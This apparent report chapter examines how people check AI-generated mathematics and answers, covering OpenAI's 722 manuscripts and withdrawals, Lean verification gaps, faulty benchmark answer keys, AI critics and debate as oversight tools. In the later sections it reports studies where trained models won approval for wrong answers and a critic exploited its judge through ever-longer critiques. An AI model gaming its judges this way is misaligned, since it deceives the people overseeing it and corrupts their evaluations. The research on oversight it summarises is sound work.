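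Between June and October, the cost of ten solutions from OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36, but the organisers again brought in 30 experts for two days. A laboratory can produce ten times as many proofs by buying more computing time, but finding ten times as many specialists is much harder. In June, the organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find three specialists for each problem.

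Software can do a less laborious kind of grading. The developers of another system, Ansatz, tried it on the third batch and had a second language model compare its results with the published answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes these grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs, so a wrong proof that arrives at the right statement could get a good grade.

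### When someone already has the answer

The First Proof organisers had a human proof of every problem before any AI system saw it, which made the referees' work easier. The referees knew which answer was right, so they could reject Momus's solutions to problems 1 and 8 partly because it had tried to prove false statements. The human proof also showed them where a difficulty lay in problem 3. Its main idea was to connect the question with a conjecture from the 1980s, and the referees could see that none of the four systems had done this.

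The human proof helped the referees less when an AI system took a different route. For problem 5, they had to judge ProofCouncil's proof without relying on the human one, and they reached a unanimous verdict. This is good evidence that specialists can assess an unfamiliar argument without a model answer to follow. Problem 8 is less encouraging, because the referees could not use the human proof to check ProofCouncil's unsupported claim, and by the end of the meeting they thought only that it was probably true.

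First Proof's results show how well specialists can grade AI proofs of problems that people have already solved. Checking a proof of an open problem is likely to take longer and leave more room for error, because referees have no known proof to compare it with and may not know whether the statement is true, whether a short proof exists, or which step should be the hardest.

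## OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts and the shortage of people to check them

Two days before 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon to grade First Proof's third batch, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unnamed internal model. Most of the manuscripts dealt with open problems, whereas mathematicians had already solved First Proof's problems.

OpenAI posted the manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 6 October 2026. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. It sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours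 of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists large claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and a solution to a problem in operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

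### How much OpenAI had verified

About 300 of the main results came with a formal proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42%, which fits 300 of 722 manuscripts if each has one main result. The other 422 or so would then have proofs only in ordinary mathematical prose. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification. OpenAI also warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

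Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. That would help readers judge the published results, because even good screening lets through many errors when failures greatly outnumber successes. If every failed attempt had looked like a finished proof, and OpenAI had screened out 98% of them, about 74 of the 372 groups would still be wrong (counting one problem per group). The real number is probably lower, because the model may have marked some attempts as incomplete, as AI systems did in First Proof, and Lean would have exposed others.

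### Three papers withdrawn within a day

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus where a minus belonged, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

A slip this small can ruin a proof because many arguments need two quantities to cancel. If the correct expression is *x* + *x*, not *x* − *x*, the result is 2*x* instead of zero, and every later step that relied on the zero fails. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised the error had spread to other manuscripts and that he suspects people will find more.

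OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating one citation. Within about a day, it had withdrawn or changed 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The true share with faults could be higher, because a day is too short to check hundreds of research papers.

Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits its own internal audit, while Infobae writes that experts detected the error behind the withdrawals. If OpenAI's account is right, it was still finding invalid proofs after publishing them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, concluded that OpenAI had not vetted the papers enough, in an article for The Conversation that the Australian Computer Society republished (ACS, 2026).

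OpenAI promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old versions public, so outsiders can count the corrections. On 29 November, Infobae still put the number of withdrawn papers at three, but it relied on reports from October and may have missed later withdrawals.

### Too few specialists

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Even deciding what to read takes time, because OpenAI's list of abstracts runs to about 40 pages. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut told The Verge that going through it was overwhelming.

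In February, OpenAI had written of its First Proof attempts that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". First Proof's June grading gives a rough idea of how much review 722 manuscripts would need. Its 30 referees spent two days writing at least two reports on each of 39 solutions. That is at least 78 reports in 60 days of work, or 1.3 per referee per day. At that pace, writing two reports on each of OpenAI's manuscripts would take one person about 1,100 working days, or five years.

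| What the referees read | Reports | Referee-days |
|---|---|---|
| All 722 manuscripts | 1,444 | 1,110 |
| Only the 422 without a Lean proof | 844 | 650 |
| Only 7 in 30, the share Buzzard found relevant | 337 | 260 |
| All 722, if each takes three times as long | 1,444 | 3,330 |

The last row may be the most realistic for a full review. The human proofs in First Proof had at most eight pages. The ten results OpenAI published in August filled 249 pages, or about 25 each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). If the October manuscripts are similar and checking time is proportional to length, the work triples. It could grow faster than length, because a step on page 20 may depend on anything in the first 19 pages. First Proof's referees also had a human proof to consult.

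Other assumptions lower the estimate. If three referees had reported on every solution in June, their pace would have been 1.95 reports a day, and at that pace all 722 manuscripts would take about 740 referee-days. Manuscripts in the same group may also share arguments, so a referee who has read one can read the next faster.

A whole profession could do five or even fifteen years of work, but finding the right people is harder, because a number theorist can't stand in for a specialist in operator algebras. First Proof had trouble filling 30 places. Assigning three specialists to each of OpenAI's 372 groups would mean filling 1,116 places, and some people would have to fill several. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers think checking everything could take years.

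### Papers that specialists cannot follow

Adding referees would help little with a paper that none of them can understand. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee found one of his favourite problems in the release and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

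When a proof is unreadable, a specialist can't tell whether the argument has a gap or they have failed to understand it. They may reject a correct result or spend weeks on a wrong one. The manuscripts vary in quality. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better than earlier AI work had, but researchers who spoke to The Verge found nonsensical explanations and formulas, as well as results that other people had already proved.

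OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI had recommended that companies disclose the model, prompts and computing time, and provide formal proofs where possible. It also insisted that mathematicians be able to understand a result before others build on it. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stressed that its involvement was not an endorsement and called publication a first step towards human understanding of the results.

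OpenAI followed only part of this advice. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company gave an average computing cost but no figures for individual problems, and that it withheld the prompts. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 groups and promised clearer writing and better citations in future releases.

### Arguments that cross fields

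A proof can also require more kinds of expertise than one person has, even if each part is readable. The clearest example is OpenAI's later announcement, on 26 October, that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who held it back because they wanted "to be convinced that it is correct".

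About a month later, the committee released the manuscript with assessments of its parts. Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician who is hostile to the claim, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessments of the main part mostly compare the Lean code with the claims in prose. Two further parts apply the methods to theories of particles, and he calls the assessments of those parts "highly incomplete".

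OpenAI described one of those parts as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Woit's own objection is that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. A specialist in mathematical analysis could check every inequality in that part without noticing the omission. A particle physicist would probably notice it but might not be able to check the inequalities.

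If specialists each check part of such a manuscript, someone still has to check how the parts fit together. One specialist may confirm a result for almost every case while the next assumes it holds for every case, which is the mistake ChatGPT made in First Proof's problem 5. It is unclear from one enormous manuscript how many of the 722 have this difficulty, and the mathematicians quoted on the October release complained more about its volume and prose.

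### What a Lean proof guarantees

Formal proof removes much of this work. Lean starts from a few axioms, or basic assumptions, and accepts a step only if it follows from them by fixed rules. A small part of the program, called the kernel, makes the final check, so readers need to trust the kernel but not the AI that wrote the proof. A sign error like the one in the withdrawn manuscripts would make the check fail. The length of the proof and the number of fields it draws on matter much less, because the kernel checks every step the same way.

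People must still confirm that the statement Lean has checked is the one that mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. Twin primes show how easily the two can differ. These are pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many of them. In Lean, one could write that beyond every number *n* there is a larger number *p* such that both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime:

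```lean
-- the intended conjecture
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p > n, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)

-- one symbol changed
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p > n, Nat.Prime p → Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

The symbol `∧` means "and", while `→` means "if … then". The second version therefore requires only a number *p* larger than *n* such that *if* *p* is prime, then *p* + 2 is prime too. Any even number above 2 meets this condition, because it isn't prime and the "if" never applies. Choosing *p* = 2*n* + 4 is enough to prove the second version. Lean would accept the proof, which is valid but doesn't establish anything about twin primes.

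Catching the wrong symbol may take someone who knows both Lean, to read the line, and number theory, to know what it should mean. Statements in current research can also depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change the theorem's meaning. Reading the statement and its definitions should still take far less time than refereeing the whole proof. People also have to judge things Lean doesn't check, such as whether the result is new, whether the author has credited earlier work, and whether anyone needs it.

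OpenAI's 300 formal proofs therefore reduce the work of checking the release but do not eliminate it. Lee writes that mathematicians may not accept them, because people have already found problems in AI-written formal proofs, including one for OpenAI's most famous claim.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow:

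∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*,  with ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (a measure of internal friction) and *f* any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere in a finite time, which they call a singularity.

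An irregular force *f*, or forcing term, could itself cause a singularity, so the prize version requires the force to be smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to build singularities from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth. OpenAI claims to have found a singularity with a smooth combined force. On its own, this would not settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

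About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to find the proof, and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, said he was thrilled to see it solved. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on closely related problems, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

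A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean code with OpenAI's paper. In a study published on 6 October, the same day as the 722 manuscripts, they showed that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

If so, Lean checked a different proof from the one people are reading, and few people can read the Lean version. The million-dollar question could still be answered, because one valid proof is enough. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't assume that Lean verified it. The paper also builds on methods that few mathematicians used before the announcement, since most people working on these equations had turned to computer simulations.

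The Clay Institute has called the problem "apparently" solved and said people still have to examine and verify the proof, Mediafax reports. The institute's prize rules have long required publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement, OpenAI could not have won the prize before September 2028. Two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, according to Hindustan Times.

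### Two views of the October release

Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the publication of the 722 manuscripts began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics, and he ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result. AGMAI did not endorse any of the work, but said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI released everything under an open licence, so anyone can study, correct or build on the proofs. If Sutherland is right that most of the proofs will hold up, mathematicians have received more answers at once than they could have expected to get in years.

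The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared its statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Lee asks who should make sense of arguments that at first read like slop. OpenAI chose how much to publish and when, but most of the checking falls to people it does not employ.

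Mathematicians can ignore the manuscripts, but that is harder for anyone already working on one of the problems. A doctoral student whose thesis topic appears in the list has to find out whether the proof is right before deciding whether to continue. If she gives up and the proof is wrong, the release will have delayed the solution. Buckmaster told Business Insider that the release had upended the work of many mathematicians early in their careers.

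Bryna Kra of Northwestern University fears that mathematicians will become more secretive. Colleagues who see an early draft often find its mistakes, so secrecy would also reduce this ordinary checking. Tao has observed that AI results lead to "many fewer seminars, workshops, collaborations, or other activities" than traditional breakthroughs do. Specialists normally use such events to understand and test a new proof.

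Townsend thinks OpenAI should have started by announcing only the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. About 300 results would still have been a huge release, and the company could have added the others as it verified them. This would have delayed some correct results, but it might have kept the three withdrawn papers from being released.

OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on the results. It could also afford to pay for refereeing. At $100 an hour, 1,110 eight-hour days of refereeing would cost about $890,000, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars. Payment might persuade more specialists to take part, but training new ones takes years.

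## Checking answers when the expert is no longer the better judge

A mathematician who finds a false step in one of OpenAI's manuscripts can usually trust her judgment over the model's. This becomes less safe as models improve. If a model is nearly always right and an expert disagrees with it, the expert is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 2% of them wrong. An expert reads every answer and flags 60% of the errors, but also 5% of the correct answers. She flags 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 49 of the 980 correct ones, so only 12 of her 61 flags, or about one in five, are sound. In general,

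share of flags that are sound = *e* × *d* / (*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

where *e* is the model's error rate, *d* the expert's detection rate and *f* her false alarm rate. The table shows what happens if the model improves and the expert stays the same. The last column assumes that she overrules the model whenever she flags an answer, which corrects every error she flags but spoils every correct answer she flags.

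| Model's errors per 1,000 answers | Sound flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are sound | Errors if she overrules every flagged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 75% | 120 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% | 85 |
| 50 | 30 | 48 | 39% | 68 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 20% | 57 |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 11% | 54 |
| 5 | 3 | 50 | 6% | 52 |

With these rates, overruling the model reduces errors only if the model is wrong on more than 7.7% of questions. If the model is wrong on 2%, overruling it nearly triples the number of errors.

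Her flags are still useful when only 2% of the model's answers are wrong. A flagged answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, compared with less than 1% for an unflagged one, so a flag is enough reason to recheck an answer but not to change it. If she could cut her false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, more than half of her flags would be correct. But someone who learns that the model is nearly always right may also flag fewer of the real errors, as radiologists do when cancers are rare.

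### Physicians editing better answers

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) suggests that physicians may be approaching this point with written health advice. It tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using grading criteria written by physicians. In one experiment, OpenAI asked physicians to write the best reply they could. Some worked alone, while others saw replies from OpenAI's models and tried to improve them.

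Physicians who started from replies by models from about September 2024 improved on them on average, but those who started from replies by April 2025 models did not. Physicians who worked without AI scored lower than either generation of models.

The scores may understate what the physicians contributed. A model graded the replies against long lists of points that a good reply should cover, which may favour long replies. Physicians also don't normally write chatbot answers. An average can hide valuable corrections too, because a physician who removes one dangerous sentence and shortens ten good replies may score lower overall. HealthBench therefore shows only that physicians' edits stopped raising the average score, not that physicians could no longer recognise errors.

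### Answer keys that experts got wrong

Developers often test models on questions that experts have written and answered in advance. If a model disagrees with the answer key, the test counts the model as wrong. Audits of three well-known tests found that the key was often at fault.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of several hundred problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. Most of the problems would take a specialist hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

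AI did much of the searching for errors. A month before the update, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. If the old answer key was wrong on 40% of the problems, and Fable 5 solves 87% of both those problems and the rest, its answers would differ from the old key on about 48 of every 100 problems. The model would be right in 35 of these cases, the key in 8, and neither in 5. This assumes that every correction changed the answer, but some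 may have changed only the question.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected difficult questions from a large group of contributors. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI analysis. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who first reviewed the questions had spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check them fully.

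The listed answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and it may not be a gas. Scale AI, which helped create the test, later had experts recheck questions in biology, chemistry and health. It estimated that the experts disputed about 18% of them, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

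The way contributors chose the questions probably made the problem worse. They had to show that leading models' answers didn't match the key, and a correct answer won't match a wrong key. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models answer 80% of all questions correctly. The models will appear to fail on all 50 questions with wrong keys and on 190 of the other 950, so 21% of the 240 questions in the finished test will have a wrong key. If the models were right 95% of the time, more than half of the test questions would have a wrong key.

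*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's search for faults in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark METR used when it had maintainers review AI fixes. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. That would be 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 problems had no faults.

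Three experts reviewed each of these problems before OpenAI included it in 2024, but they missed some faults. For example, one test loads a function called `get_annotation`, although the problem never mentions that name. A programmer could solve the problem correctly, name the function something else, and fail. People found the faults this time, but they used a model's repeated failures to decide where to look.

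OpenAI compared AI and human checkers on the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task and judged 249 broken. The engineers named tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

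The higher count may include some false alarms, so it doesn't prove that the engineers were better checkers. Both groups also worked from the filter's list, so neither could find faults in the 445 tasks it left out.

These audits show that experts make many mistakes when they write or check hard questions quickly, but not that they had become unable to judge the answers. Specialists could usually decide whether a specific fault was real once someone pointed it out and gave them time. People use AI critics in the hope that experts can also do this when an AI points out the fault.

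### AI critics

When an AI critic lists its objections to an answer, a person can judge those few points instead of searching the whole answer for faults, and confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The program checked whether a file's path began with those characters, so it would also accept a file in `/safedir-old`. The critic pointed out this problem with similar folder names, which a programmer can confirm in a minute.

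OpenAI built the critic, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to rate different critiques of the altered code. They then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training examples that people had rated "flawless".

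Better human reviewers would have narrowed the gap. Some programs used Python libraries that the contractors didn't know, so they were not always experts in what they were checking. McAleese and colleagues write that some people could surely outperform the models.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. Its longer critiques covered more real problems but contained more false ones and more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. These teams of contractor and model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, which is the study's best evidence for keeping a person involved.

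False alarms remain a problem with some newer critics. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had GPT-5 check legal citations, only about 41% of its objections were justified. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts from a single venue. It judged such models useful for suggesting comments under human oversight, but unsuitable for scoring papers, screening them or checking figures.

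In other work, critics have helped judges catch wrong answers without leading them to reject many more correct ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges proposed solutions to programming and logic puzzles, with and without a critic. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as it did without the critic.

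A model that criticises an answer can also share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. *ACT as Human* (2025), a paper on using models to label data, got better results when one model criticised another's work than when a model criticised its own. It cites research showing that models tend to favour their own output. Different models can share blind spots too, which could weaken the three-model traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested.

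The first example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a critic has the same 60% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate as the expert, and they make their mistakes independently. Their flags will overlap on about seven of the 20 errors and two or three of the 980 correct answers. About 75% of the answers flagged by both will be wrong, compared with 20% of all the answers the expert flags. But if the critic can't detect 12 of the 20 errors because it has learned the same falsehoods as the author, their flags will overlap on only about three errors. Slightly more than half of the answers flagged by both will then be wrong, and at most one of them will flag each of the other 17 errors.

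### Debate and breaking a task into steps

When a person can't tell whether a critic is right, another model can answer the critic. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a less able judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so the honest side would tend to win. If so, training models to win debates should make them more truthful.

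Debate may also shrink the question the judge has to answer. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a 1,000-step calculation. The judge asks whether they agree on the value at step 500. If they do, their dispute begins later, and if not, it begins at or before that step. Halving the range about ten times leaves one step where the systems agree on the input but not the output, and the judge has to check only that step.

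Many arguments can't be divided this way. A legal or medical judgment may depend on weighing all the evidence together. A dishonest system can also make an argument so tangled that its opponent can recognize it is wrong but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have proposed more complicated forms of debate to address it.

The largest recent experiment with people offers moderate support for debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people without training in the subjects discussed. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The researchers made sure that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

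In the main debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, and answered participants' questions. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

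People who read the debate still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two groups' final scores differed by about nine points, which could be due to chance with roughly 100 people per condition. Participants' confidence gave some indication of who was right. In the combined sample of debate readers, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

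AI judges benefited less consistently. When the researchers gave them no initial false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion among judges sometimes made things worse. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. This pattern reversed in groups of different models.

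Whether debate helps a judge may depend on what the critic offers. Elasky and colleagues found a benefit only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one successful pairing, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. The critic could name an input on which a program failed, or an example that didn't fit a proposed pattern, and the judge could try it.

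In the two pairings without a benefit, judges checked less after hearing the critic and treated its objections as evidence in themselves. A single independent critique gave nearly all the gain, and longer debates added no measurable benefit. The explanation is still tentative because there were only five pairings, and the tasks were limited to those with answers a program could check.

Weak judges may do better when AI advisers collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of advisers. A shared conclusion is easier to follow than a dispute, but the judge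 may learn less if both advisers make the same mistake.

Debate can also affect what a model learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, rated its answer correct. The model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, much as Wen and colleagues' models did with human evaluators. The researchers then had the model also act as a critic, with a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution.

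With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. The critic helped more by keeping accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy fell, and a developer who lacked the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by capping critiques at 150 words, but acknowledge that the cap also prevents useful explanations. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

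### Waiting for the outcome

People can check some answers without understanding the reasoning behind them. A chemist can make the compound that a model recommends and measure whether it works. A hospital can randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI system and count how many in each group recover. The Swedish breast-screening trial made this kind of comparison by counting cancers. Anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof written in Lean, while Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls checking ordinary proofs "extremely labor intensive".

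Outcome tests take time, and people may have to act before the results arrive. If a model forecasts which patients will develop a disease within ten years, physicians need ten years to learn whether it was right, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Physicians also need many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a forecaster who is right 85% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time, they need roughly 900 resolved forecasts from each.

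Researchers can't always save time by testing a model on past events, because the model may have learned the results in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, the model recalled a detail of a later software release that the hidden tests required.

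Rare harms are even harder to detect. A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including one case of a harm that affects one person in 10,000. The trial would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance, and a single case would probably not be enough to show that the drug caused it. A model's advice could therefore improve average results in a trial and still contain an error that occasionally kills someone.

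People must also choose the right outcome to measure. The faulty coding tests were precise, but they didn't always measure whether the program solved the problem. An AI system that shortened hospital stays might do so by sending patients home too early. Noticing this requires an understanding of medicine, but not necessarily the ability to make the system's recommendations.

### Whether people still make the judgment

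Supporters of these methods can argue that people have always judged work they couldn't do themselves. A jury may decide between two expert witnesses, and an airline passenger relies on inspectors whose work she couldn't repeat. Critics and debates can turn a question too hard for a person into one she can answer. Someone who could not have found the fault in the file-opening program can still see why `/safedir-old` would pass the check. She believes the critic because its example works, regardless of who suggested it.

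People also choose the critics, test them with planted errors and decide what to do with their objections. Contractors rejected many of CriticGPT's comments, and Epoch AI held its corrections for human review. Carro and colleagues consider debate a viable route to human oversight, though their results make them doubt fully automated versions.

The opposing argument is that a person can check an objection the critic raises, but if it raises none, the lack of an objection is all she has to go on. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the conference AAAI-26, in which one AI system reviewed papers and another, OpenAI's o4-mini, looked for problems in the reviews. The organisers then inspected every review that o4-mini had flagged. Because o4-mini had not seen the papers, it could easily miss a well-written review that misdescribed one. For the reviews it didn't flag,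 this check relied entirely on o4-mini.

Even when the critic objects, a person who can't check the objection has to decide which model sounds more trustworthy, and a better model may also be better at sounding right. The people who design these methods may not notice when that happens. Kenton and colleagues discovered that their critic was winning by writing more because they used mathematics problems with known answers. They would have no known answers to compare with on the open questions where developers most want help.

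Each argument is right about a different kind of objection. A person still makes the judgment herself if a critic model gives her a counterexample, a quotation or a calculation that she can check. If it gives her an opinion that she can't check, she is trusting another model, even if she formally signs the decision. A medical board that approves an AI recommendation because three models agree is mostly trusting those models, although it may have good reason to.

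People can rely less on a critic's judgment by checking a random sample of the answers it passed. If they find no errors in 300 of them, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest are wrong. But this works only if they judge the sample correctly. If 1% of the sample were wrong, an expert with the detection and false alarm rates from the first example would find about two of the three errors and wrongly flag about 15 correct answers. To work out which flags were right, the organisers would need several specialists, the original sources and plenty of time, as OpenAI's engineers had. That would be far too expensive for every answer a model produces, but it may be affordable for 300.
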